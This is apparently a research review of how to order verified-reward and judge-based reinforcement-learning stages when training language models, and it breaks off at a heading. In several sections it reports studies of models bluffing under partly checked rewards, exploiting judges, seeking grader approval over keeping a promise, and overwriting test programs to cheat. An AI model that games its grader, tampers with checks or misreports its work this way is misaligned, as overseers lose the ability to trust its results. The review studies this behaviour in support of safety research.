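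Zhou and colleagues found an explanation in the solutions' errors. Weak models often made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while a strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, making the solution look sound. Using a stronger judge did little to solve this problem, since GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge shrank as the solutions came from stronger models.

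Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers (J) would drop from 0.68 to 0.17. A policy trained on that reward would learn far more slowly, or would learn to produce the accepted mistakes if they shared a pattern.

But a stronger policy also makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the weaker model gets 40% of its answers right and the stronger one 80%, and the judge accepts all the correct ones:

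| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 20% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 32% | 83% |
| Wrong and accepted, out of all answers | 19% | 17% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 32% | 17% |

Here the stronger model gets slightly fewer undeserved rewards, and a much larger share of its rewards is deserved. A verified stage would increase the number of undeserved rewards only if the share of mistakes the judge accepts rose by a larger factor than the error rate fell. With these acceptance rates, the number stays the same if the error rate falls by a factor of 2.6.

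The experiment also compares different models, not one model before and after a verified stage, and the researchers did not train any policy against these judges. All the problems had definite answers, so a developer would normally score them with an answer key. The experiment does not show whether better reasoning also makes flattery or irrelevant detail harder to spot.

Gao and colleagues found no sign that larger policies exploit a reward model more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the true reward, though the larger policy had less to gain. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes of GPT-3. Gao and colleagues also expected that their scaling law might break down for models capable of actively manipulating their reward.

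### Checks that teach bluffing

The verified stage can leave bad habits of its own. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study rewards that can check one verdict but not its opposite. A model judging whether a program is correct can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no set of tests can prove.

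Suppose the reward pays b for "correct" without checking it, and r for an input that really makes the program fail. On a buggy program, the bluff "correct" always earns b. An honest attempt earns p × r on average, where p is the model's success rate at finding such inputs. Training should therefore favour honesty when

p × r / b > 1

One of the code models in the study had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If both verdicts earn the same reward, the ratio is 0.735 and training favours the bluff, even though a program computes every reward. Making the reward for a failing input 1.5 times as large raises the ratio to 1.10.

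Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where the unchecked one was wrong. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffs could replace them. Rewarding honesty far more caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

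On one kind of logic puzzle, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations could still tell true statements from false ones after a collapse. The model had retained the information, but training had taught it to give the answer that was rewarded.

The same study contains some of the most direct evidence for premise 4. In the logic puzzles, a model has to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and a program can check a justification for either verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding only verdicts with a valid justification, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a reward that also covered unproved claims that the statement follows, with r about 1.39 times b.

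The ratio under this second reward is 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 for the original model, which favours bluffing, and 0.77 × 1.39 = 1.07 after the fully checked stage, which favours honesty. The results matched these ratios. The model remained at least 67% honest in all three runs with the checked stage first. When training used the second reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and was at most 47% after 160 steps.

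Putting the more reliable reward first helped here, and the researchers can explain why using a quantity they measured. But the result comes from one small model on one task, and the later reward had a single known gap, whereas a judge may have many. The first stage also worked because it checked both verdicts. Even a stage called "verified" could have taught the model to bluff before the later stage began if it had rewarded unproved claims.

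### Learning what the grader wants

Even when a check has no gaps, a policy can learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). It is hard to detect while the grader rewards the right things, because a policy that pursues approval then behaves the same way as one that pursues the task.

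Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model follows its grader or the company's leadership by changing what the model believes about them. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and papers saying that graders reward one style of Python code and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy learned the reverse. Suppose the first copy uses the first style in 70% of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30%. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves a gap of 40 points, which means that the model tends to follow the grader when the two disagree. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

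Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the articles set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap between them stayed small.

The team also tested honesty. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the work without the tool. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended strongly on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early checkpoint's behaviour changed little. To check their method, the team measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit rewards. On one style of code, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

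This matters for premise 4 because a policy that has learned to work out what its grader rewards could carry that habit into the judged stage, where the grader is easier to exploit. It would then look for the judge's weaknesses even if it could do the task honestly. But the experiment compares early and late checkpoints, not verifiable and judge-based rewards. A long judged stage might teach the same habit, perhaps faster, so the result is a reason for caution about long reinforcement learning in general and does not favour either order.

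The variety of tasks may matter as well as the length of training. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick for geometry doesn't help in programming, while working out what the grader rewards can help in both. If this is right, spending most of the training on many different verified tasks, as premise 3 recommends, carries a risk that the checkers' error rates don't measure. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to compare the effects of verified and judged stages.

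### The same two stages in both orders

All of this assumes that the judged stage comes last, which many people would consider the wrong order. Suppose two developers start with the same model and use the same two training stages. One stage is 500 steps of mathematics scored with an answer key, and the other is 100 steps of general questions scored by a judge that overrates confident answers.

If a developer trains on mathematics first, the model becomes a good problem solver, but the judged stage then teaches it to state guesses as facts, and it still has that habit when the developer releases it. With the judged stage first, the model picks up the same habit early but then goes through 500 steps of mathematics training in which a wrong answer earns nothing, however confident it sounds. This suggests that the most reliable reward should come last rather than first, because no later training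 corrects the faults of the final stage.

How much the mathematics stage would correct a habit depends on whether the habit goes along with wrong answers. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, four confident and four cautious, and four of the eight are right. If only one of the confident answers is right, their average advantage is −0.5, and training discourages the confident tone. If two of them are right, their average advantage is 0, and training neither encourages nor discourages the tone. Flattery in a conversation about a family quarrel might never appear in the mathematics stage, so no update would act on it directly.

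Similarly, the models trained by Egashira and colleagues usually kept their trigger word even when a perfect checker scored every other step. A reliable last stage can therefore correct the part of a habit that lowers reward and leave the rest in place.

Training on verified rewards also leaves faults, such as the mixed languages and hard-to-read text of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. A later stage can correct these if its judge scores readable text higher, but a developer who ends with mathematics has no such stage. The rule that the last stage should be reliable therefore needs a qualification, because a reward can reliably identify correct answers without measuring readability.

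Faults learned in an early stage can also grow in a later one. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. During later reinforcement learning, the models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their real performance only stopped improving. The samples are small, and the early stage was supervised fine-tuning, not training with a judge. Still, if training with a judge leads a model to cheat even occasionally, a later verified stage with a loophole could make the cheating worse instead of correcting it. This favours putting the judge last or closing such loopholes in the later checks.

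A developer who ends with judge-based training can also limit the damage without another training stage, by saving checkpoints and releasing one from before an independent measure of quality begins to fall. Under the overoptimization law, this gives up fairly little of the gain, since most of it comes early. But it protects only against faults the developer measures.

For the developer who ends with mathematics, five hundred steps could weaken useful skills learned from the judge's rewards, such as explaining clearly, along with the false confidence. Ending with the judge puts the mathematical skill at similar risk, so choosing between the two orders requires knowing how much of each skill remains after the other stage.

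## What later stages do to skills learned earlier

Premise 5 holds that the gains from a verified stage survive the judged stage after it. Testing it means training one model on the same tasks in different orders and scoring every task at the end. Li and colleagues did this at Huawei for *OMNI-THINKER*, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a judge for only one of their four tasks:

| Task | Training prompts | Reward | Test |
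| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 12,000 word problems | Match with the answer key | Average of six problem sets |
| Code | About 12,000 problems | Unit tests | BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench |
| Questions | 5,500 general-knowledge questions | Exact match with the known answer | MMLU-Pro |
| Writing | 6,650 conversations | GPT-4.1-mini compares the answer with a reference text | Win rate against GPT-4 on MT-Bench |

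### Choosing an order by backward transfer

Backward transfer is the effect of training on one task on the performance of another task learned earlier. Measuring it for every possible order would take 24 long training runs. Li and colleagues instead trained four separate models, one per task, and tested each of them on all four tasks:

| Tested on | Starting model | Trained on code | Trained on mathematics | Trained on questions | Trained on writing |
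| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 29.6 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| Mathematics | 55.5 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Questions | 41.5 | 40.1 | 37.9 | 51.3 | 42.0 |
| Writing | 74.2 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 63.0 | 78.3 |

Training on another task raises the code score by 0.6 points on average, but lowers mathematics by 0.1, questions by 1.5 and writing by 4.6. Li and colleagues train first on the tasks that lose least, so their order is code, mathematics, questions, writing. Most of the loss in writing comes from training on questions, which lowers the writing score from 74.2 to 63.0.

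The same numbers give a forecast for any order. The rule that reproduces the pattern in the paper's forecasts is

predicted score on a task = score after training on that task alone × the product, over all later stages, of (score on the task after that stage's training alone / starting score)

With only the questions and writing stages, if writing comes last, the predicted scores are 78.3 for writing and 51.3 × 42.0 / 41.5 = 51.9 for questions. If writing comes first, the questions stage is predicted to cut the writing score to 78.3 × 63.0 / 74.2 = 66.5, and the predicted questions score is 51.3. Putting writing last should therefore gain about 12 points on writing without lowering the questions score. The rule assumes that each stage improves the model as much as it would improve the original model, regardless of earlier stages.

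Li and colleagues ranked all 24 orders this way. With forecasts from the test sets, their chosen order ranks second, just behind the same order with mathematics before code, and its exact reverse ranks second to last. But a developer should choose an order using validation data rather than the test sets, and the validation ranking is much less clear. Its top order is code, writing, mathematics, then questions, and an order that begins with writing ranks fourth. Li and colleagues rejected the top order because of what they had learned about entropy.

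The test-set forecasts also depend heavily on the order of mathematics and questions, which both have verifiable rewards. The predicted question score is above 50 in every order that puts mathematics before questions and below 40 in every order that puts it after. The single-task scores in the table above imply a smaller drop, to about 47, so the forecasts apparently come from a different set of measurements.

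### What happened in the trained orders

Li and colleagues trained four of the orders in full and also trained a model on all the tasks mixed together:

| Training | Code | Questions | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| All tasks mixed | 32.1 | 48.8 | 83.0 |
| Code, mathematics, questions, writing | 35.4 | 52.2 | 84.2 |
| Questions, mathematics, code, writing | 31.6 | 39.0 | 79 |
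| Questions, writing, code, mathematics | 31.9 | 36.3 | 82 |
| Writing, questions, mathematics, code | 32.7 | 22.6 | 75.0 |

The chosen order did best on all three tasks. It also reached 60.4 in mathematics, compared with 54.8 for mixed training. The model kept what it had learned from verifiable rewards through the final writing stage. Its code and question scores are within a point of the single-task models' scores, and its mathematics score is 3.5 points higher. This is the best direct support for premise 5.

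The other rows give less support to a simple rule about judges. The second order also ends with writing, but its question score is 13 points lower than the chosen order's. In the third order, two verified stages follow the writing stage, and writing still scores 82, compared with a forecast of 73. The writing scores for these two orders have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so there is no sign that code and mathematics damaged the writing skill. All three orders with poor question scores put mathematics after questions, a problem the forecasts predicted.

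The lead over mixed training in mathematics is also uncertain, because it grew from 1.3 to 5.6 points between versions of the paper. The earlier version gives 59.6 for the chosen order, a number that still appears in the later text, and its scores for mixed training average 58.3. The whole change comes from AIME and AMC, two competition tests with only a few dozen problems each. Scores on the other four sets are the same in both versions, and the chosen order leads on those by an average of 2.8 points. The versions also differ on whether mixed training had a KL penalty, which the chosen order did not have. The 1.2-point lead in writing is too small to mean much.

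### Entropy carried from one stage to the next

The reverse order's question score of 22.6 is the worst result in the table, barely more than half of the starting model's score and far below the forecast of 38. Li and colleagues explain this in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices of next token are. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 if their probabilities are 50% each, and 0.06 if they are 99% and 1%.

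Training on mathematics or code lowered entropy on all four tasks, and training on writing raised it. The size of the change depended more on the training task than on the task on which it was measured. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns something like a higher or lower sampling temperature, which applies to everything it writes. A question stage that follows a writing stage would therefore start from a policy that samples words too randomly.

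Small changes in randomness add up over a long answer. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of making a fatal error at each of 100 points in an answer. About 37% of its answers will then have no fatal error. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 increases the chance of an error at each point to 2.1%, and the share of answers without one falls to 12%. This leaves the model far fewer good answers to learn from.

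To test this explanation, Li and colleagues went back to the original model and changed only the training temperature. With questions, raising it from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced the final score from 51.4 to 13.9, even though they tested both models at a temperature of zero. With writing, lowering it from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the score from 78.3 to 82.5, most of the way to the 84.2 reached with the chosen order. A change in randomness can therefore affect scores as much as the order of stages does, even without an earlier stage.

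The researchers did not measure whether a writing stage raises the model's effective temperature by as much as 0.2, and they describe their account as mostly qualitative. The account also cannot explain every loss. In the second order, the question stage comes first, so no writing stage can have disturbed it, yet the question score ends at 39. If entropy is the cause, a developer could lower the sampling temperature after a stage that has raised entropy, which is easier than reordering the stages.

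### Three explanations for one order

The reason the chosen order worked matters for premise 5. The order was code, mathematics, questions, then writing. It runs from the least forgettable task to the most forgettable, from tasks that lower entropy to one that raises it, and from checks to a judge. Li and colleagues note that their ordering happens to match increasing subjectivity. The experiment includes no order that would separate these principles. If writing did better last because it is easily forgotten, it would also do better last with a perfectly reliable reward.

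Reward reliability also doesn't easily explain some of the results. Exact match on questions is a fixed check, but moving the question stage before mathematics is associated with the largest losses in the table. The researchers also didn't measure how often GPT-4.1-mini was wrong or whether the policy exploited it.

Another problem is that the writing test also relies on a language model's preference. If the policy had learned a style that pleases judges, a later stage that removed that style would appear to have caused forgetting. All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, which had already been instruction-tuned.

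### Chat and mathematics in both orders

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test from Baidu in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B in two stages, one on about 8,500 mathematics problems scored against an answer key and the other on about 7,500 chat prompts scored by a reward model. They tried both orders, with two passes over each set, and reset the reference model between stages.

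The two orders led to similar trade-offs between the skills, and putting chat first was slightly better on average. There was no clear benefit from putting the verified stage first.

Combining chat and mathematics stages hurt chat in either order. When chat came first, the mathematics stage sharply reduced the chat score. When chat came second, the model never learned it as well as a model trained on chat alone and ended 9.6 points behind, an effect Cai and colleagues call rigidity. Mathematics was much less sensitive. When it came second, the model ended only 1.3 points behind one trained on mathematics alone, and when it came first, the chat stage lowered the mathematics score less than the mathematics stage had lowered the chat score in the reverse order. Adding instruction following as a third stage, after chat and mathematics, lowered both skills further.

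Here the verified stage left the model rigid and made the next stage less productive. This is a problem for the argument that reliable rewards should come first, which usually treats the verified stage as a foundation. Cai and colleagues again point to entropy, which mathematics training lowered and chat training raised. After mathematics training, a model tries fewer kinds of chat answer, so GRPO has less variety to select from. A model trained on chat first explores more solutions to mathematics problems. They therefore recommend starting with the domain that preserves high entropy, which is the opposite of Li and colleagues' advice.

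The two studies' results conflict less than their advice does. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of their stages, the mathematics score was 58.2, only 1.4 points below the score for their chosen order in the same version of the paper. The question score collapsed, but Cai and colleagues had no comparable question stage. Some extra randomness may help a model find solutions to mathematics problems and still ruin training in which it must pick one of 16 written answers and copy it exactly. The studies also started from different models and used different judged rewards, and neither supports a general rule about entropy.

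As in *OMNI-THINKER*, the loss of chat skill is hard to interpret because the reward model and several of the chat tests depend on learned preferences. Part of the drop in scores may reflect shorter answers or a change in style rather than a loss of skill.

A judged stage can also damage earlier skills that its judge does not check. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an attempt to extend reinforcement learning for an Indian-language model from checkable tasks to open-ended ones scored by a judge. The trained policy became worse at answering in the language the user requested. The judge did not read the policy's hidden reasoning, so nothing kept the reasoning's length stable. Rewarding the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The released model was trained without this stage.

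The same team tried to protect the earlier skills by making 30% of the prompts in the judged stage verifiable, but this failed too. In 35% to 49% of the verifiable groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so training discarded those groups. Scores varied within every judged group, so training kept them all. Verifiable prompts therefore made up only about 18% to 22% of the groups that the policy learned from.

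### Order effects without a judge

If the order of stages mattered only when one of them had a judge, an order effect would be evidence about reliability. It also matters when every reward is a fixed check. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, with 5,000 problems in each domain and a known answer to every problem. Mathematics and science show the largest effect among the pairs:

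| Training | Mathematics | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 |

Training on mathematics first gave higher scores on both tests. Training on it after science lowered the science score by about a third. Puzzle scores changed by less than 2 points, whichever domain came before or after puzzles.

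When a model trained on mathematics, science and logic in sequence, the best order (logic, mathematics, science) averaged 69.3 and the worst (science, mathematics, logic) averaged 56.3. In the worst order, logic came last and still scored only 63.8, against 88.1 when the model trained on logic alone. No later stage followed, so forgetting cannot explain the gap. The result resembles the rigidity that Cai and colleagues found, but here every stage used verifiable rewards. Mixing the three domains averaged 71.9, better than the best order.

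The science questions were multiple-choice, so a lucky guess earned the full reward, which may have made science the least reliable of the three. Training on mathematics before science would then fit the principle of putting more reliable rewards first, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often guesses earned the reward. They suggest that what the model saw in pretraining matters, because it could recover mathematical skill from almost any kind of training but had to learn logic directly.

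The starting model can change the direction of an effect. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on single domains with verifiable rewards:

| Training | Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition-style mathematics | Puzzles | 9.1 → 24.1 | 20.8 → 27.3 |
| Competition-style mathematics | Code | 67.5 → 60.6 | 72.9 → 65.8 |
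| Countdown, an arithmetic game | Code | 67.5 → 29.6 | 72.9 → 70.5 |
| Code | MATH-500 | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| Code | Knights-and-knaves puzzles | 17.9 → 13.9 | 10.1 → 17.6 |

Training on mathematics improves performance on puzzles and worsens it on code in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Training on code improves performance on mathematics in the instruction-tuned model but worsens it in the base model. A developer who measured backward transfer on one version could therefore choose a poor order for the other.

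Part of the harm was in formatting. After code training, the base model wrote answers to other tasks in inconsistent layouts, and the scoring program could not find the final answer. A low score alone does not show whether a model has lost the expected format, which it might recover in a few steps, or the skill itself, which it would need to learn again.

Agents may be less sensitive to later training stages. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in several environments one after another and found little forgetting of earlier environments. Training in five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mix of them. However, the order substantially affected performance in environments the agents had never seen.

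### Why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training

These losses are often smaller than those from supervised fine-tuning, for a reason that affects how a developer should set up a later stage. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the new training moves the policy, measured by the KL divergence from the base model on the new task. Reinforcement learning reaches the same performance as supervised fine-tuning while moving the policy less.

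For example, suppose a model solves a type of problem 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning can raise this to 100% by keeping the correct answers the model already writes, in their existing proportions, and dropping the rest. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1 / 0.2) = 1.6. Supervised fine-tuning might instead use another author's correct answers, of a kind the model would write once in a thousand attempts. If the model learns to write only those, the divergence is ln(1 / 0.001) = 6.9. Both models now solve every problem of this type, but the second has moved more than four times as far.

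Reinforcement learning also differs in that it pushes the policy away from bad answers, so the *RL's Razor* experiments separated the two features. On science questions, they compared four methods:

| Method | Uses the model's own current answers | Uses bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement with correct answers only | Yes | No |
| SimPO, a preference method | No | Yes |
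| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No |

Both methods that train on the model's own answers reached a given performance with a much smaller KL divergence and forgot less. Learning from bad answers did not have this effect. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reached the same conclusion on several tasks and model families, and found that neither the KL penalty nor the way of computing advantages was the main cause of the reduced forgetting. Recipes that set the KL penalty to zero therefore keep the main protection against forgetting, as long as the policy still learns from its own answers.

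KL divergence may not fully explain forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two kinds of training in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by measuring how much each attention head's contribution to an existing skill deteriorated. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these internal mechanisms, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

If movement of the policy causes forgetting, a short judged stage should help protect earlier skills as well as give the policy less time to exploit the judge. By the same reasoning, a long mathematics stage could erode skills learned in an earlier chat stage, so the argument supports keeping the final stage short, whichever kind of reward it uses.

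These studies mostly measure how well a model keeps abilities it had before reinforcement learning began. A skill learned in a recent reinforcement-learning stage could be more fragile. Cai and colleagues observed a sharp drop in chat performance, which shows that a model's learning from its own answers does not always protect such a skill.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Most comparisons of order rest on one run for each order, and the differences they find can disappear when the comparison is repeated. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did 761 runs of supervised fine-tuning on competition mathematics to find out how often the better order stays better across repeated runs. Their largest difference between two orders was 6.2 points. Two repetitions of that comparison gave differences of 1.0 point in the same direction and 1.5 points in the opposite direction.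 For two of the six pairs of skills, the better order changed between independent runs.

They give a formula for the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × σ × √(2 / k)

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and k is the number of runs for each order. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.) If σ is 2 points, one run per order can detect a difference of 7.9 points, and four runs can detect 4.0. Trying many orders makes matters worse. With 24 orders that are in truth equally good, chance alone would put the best about 8 points above the worst.

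By this standard, the 30-point gap in question scores in *OMNI-THINKER* and the 15-point gap in science that Yang and colleagues report are very unlikely to be noise. The slight average advantage of training on chat first could easily be noise. Chen and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, so a developer would have to measure σ again for reinforcement learning.

They also found that the better order can change during a single training run. The result of a comparison that reports only the final checkpoint may therefore depend on when the researchers stopped training.

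### An experiment that would isolate reliability

No published comparison keeps the tasks fixed and changes only the reliability of their rewards. Such an experiment is feasible because researchers can deliberately make a reliable reward worse. They could use mathematics problems with a good answer key and programming exercises with thorough tests. A small language model that sees neither the key nor the tests would provide a second reward for each task, like the judges that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye used on programming exercises. The key and the tests would remain available as hidden measures of true performance, whichever reward the policy trains on.

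The researchers would then train in both orders under three conditions:

| Condition | Mathematics first | Code first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable reward for mathematics, judge for code | Reliable stage first | Judged stage first |
| Judge for mathematics, reliable reward for code | Judged stage first | Reliable stage first |
| Reliable rewards for both | Effect of the tasks alone | Effect of the tasks alone |

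If only the tasks determine which order works better, the same order should win in every row. If the reliability of the reward also matters, using the judge for mathematics instead of code should shift the advantage towards training on code first.

Suppose the average true scores in the first row are 70 with mathematics first and 64 with code first, and those in the second row are 67 and 65. Mathematics first scores higher by 6 points in the first row and by 2 in the second. The average of these margins, 4 points, is the advantage of doing mathematics first. Half the difference between them, 2 points, is the advantage of putting the reliable reward first. A developer who ran only the first row would attribute all 6 points to reliability.

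With σ at 2 points, detecting a reliability effect of 2 points would take eight runs in each of the four cells that involve a judge, or 32 runs in total. That would take a lot of compute for a large model but is feasible for one with a few billion parameters. The researchers should compare the orders at several training lengths and track entropy after every stage, because a judge might change entropy as well as reward the wrong answers. To test whether entropy explains the result, they could also adjust the sampling temperature so that the model's outputs are equally random at the start of the second stage in every run.

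A further condition would replace the judge with a check that makes random errors, with the error rate set so that the policy initially learns as fast as it does with the judge. If the order matters just as much with random errors, slower learning is probably the cause. If it matters only with the judge, the cause is more likely to be the policy exploiting the judge, as the argument for putting reliable rewards first assumes.

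## The order of stages in published training recipes

Developers have published training recipes that give an order of stages, usually a reason for it, and sometimes scores after every stage. These scores come from much longer training than the controlled comparisons. However, no developer has published a controlled comparison of stage orders for a released model, and hardly any team reports results for the same model trained in two orders.

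Chang and colleagues put RLHF at the end of *Rufus-Air* because they consider its reward the easiest to game. Several other recipes also end with a judge-based stage, and DeepSeek's reason for this order is the closest to theirs.

### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned its pretrained model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, mainly on reasoning. Next it collected about 600,000 good solutions from that model, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set. The last stage was a second round of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek added preference rewards only for the final 400 steps and continued to score reasoning prompts with rules.

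*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each step. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and Codeforces is a site for programming contests.

| Test | First fine-tuning | First reinforcement learning | Second fine-tuning | Final model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IFEval | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
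| AlpacaEval | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised Arena-Hard by 16.7 points and AIME by 1.7, which is about half a problem on a 30-problem test. The judge can't account for all of these gains, although they look like the result of a judge improving the model's conversation while preserving its reasoning. The first 1,300 steps used no preference rewards, and the last 400 mixed them with rule-based ones. The Codeforces rating also rose by 283 points, which a reward model for helpful conversation is unlikely to have caused. Scores from step 1,300 would have separated the effects of the two parts, but the table gives scores only for the start and end of the stage.

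The Arena-Hard gain also needs some caution because of how DeepSeek made its reward model. DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format, and trained the reward model on 66,000 of these comparisons. It therefore trained the policy towards the kind of verdict the benchmark measures. Answer length probably doesn't explain the gain, because DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the training data and gave the benchmark's judge only the part of each response after the reasoning.

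DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only 400 steps because it had seen problems with longer training. In the run the paper shows, the helpfulness reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces falls. For the same reason, on tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relies on supervised examples and does only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

Like the overoptimization law, this is a reason to keep judged training short, but not a reason to put it late. One practical advantage of putting it late is that the policy already has skills that a check can measure, so the developer can treat a fall in its Codeforces score as a sign to stop.

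R1 is also weaker evidence on forgetting than it appears, because DeepSeek started the second fine-tuning from the original pretrained model. Skills from the first reinforcement-learning stage carried over only because the new model was trained on solutions from that stage. The rise in AIME score from 74.0 to 78.1 therefore shows that supervised training can copy a skill from one model to another, but not that the skill would survive further training of the same parameters. Only the last stage tests whether it would, and most of that stage was also training on reasoning.

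DeepSeek used a rule rather than a judge to discourage language mixing, one of R1-Zero's faults. The rule gave a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent, left mathematics performance about the same and slightly lowered coding performance. Developers can therefore do some of the cleanup in a verified stage that they might otherwise leave to a final judged one.

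### Other recipes that end with a judge

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on a 120-billion-parameter model, describes three reinforcement-learning stages. The first trains on 21 environments at once, including mathematics, code, science, safety, puzzles and tool use. The second has the model fix bugs in real software projects, with a reward of 1 if the repaired project passes its tests. The third stage is RLHF.

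This order matches the one that the reliability argument recommends, but Nvidia gives different reasons for it. Software engineering has its own stage because its answers take much longer to generate and need more context. RLHF comes last to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Its judge follows written principles, which Nvidia uses to steer the model on subjects such as safety and the model's own identity. A developer might well want to put that kind of training last so that later stages can't undo it, though Nvidia doesn't make this argument in its report.

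The first stage, which uses 21 environments, isn't purely verified either. The same kind of judge used in the RLHF stage supplies rewards throughout it, and some of the instruction-following rewards come from rubrics. Judge-based rewards are therefore present from the beginning, and the last stage removes the others. The report gives no scores between stages, so readers can't tell what the final stage improved or made worse.

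Alibaba trained Qwen3 (2025) in a similar order. Its largest models went through reinforcement learning on reasoning with verifiable rewards, then fine-tuning to answer both with and without long reasoning, and finally general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The last stage combined rules, a judge with a reference answer, and a reward model without one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the last two stages together raised the Arena-Hard score by about 7 points and lowered the AIME 2024 score by about 2. The team accepted this loss for a more versatile model. Alibaba later released separate versions for long reasoning and for quick answers, and Wang and colleagues note that the dedicated reasoning versions did significantly better than the combined ones.

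Z.ai also trained GLM-5 (2026) first on reasoning, then on agent tasks, and then with general reinforcement learning. It used earlier checkpoints as teachers to recover skills that had weakened during these stages.

Qwen3 mostly kept its reasoning skill, as premise 5 requires. But the decline in reasoning came after a fine-tuning step and a stage with several kinds of reward, so it doesn't measure the effect of judge-based rewards alone.

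### Mathematics before code, and then mathematics again

Reliability can guide the order of stages even when none of them uses a judge. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* puts mathematics before code partly because answer keys are more reliable than test suites. However, after three stages of mathematics and a period of code, the recipe returns to mathematics for a final stage with a cap of 32,000 tokens. Because the more reliable reward comes both first and last, a developer could cite this recipe equally well for starting with that reward or for ending with it to correct the faults of earlier stages.

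Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked on both projects, give other reasons for beginning with mathematics. They recall that checking a mathematics answer is orders of magnitude faster than checking a program, so the model can update sooner. They also found that training on mathematics alone improved coding, and that later training on code didn't harm performance in mathematics. Each of these reasons would favour the same order even if both rewards were perfect.

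The benefit to coding also depends on the starting model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the mathematics stage on stronger models, the three models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, changed by +2.2, +0.7 and −0.3 points. They attributed the smaller gains to how well the models could already reason. A good reason for ordering the stages a certain way can therefore stop applying when the developer improves an earlier part of the recipe.

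### RLHF before everything else

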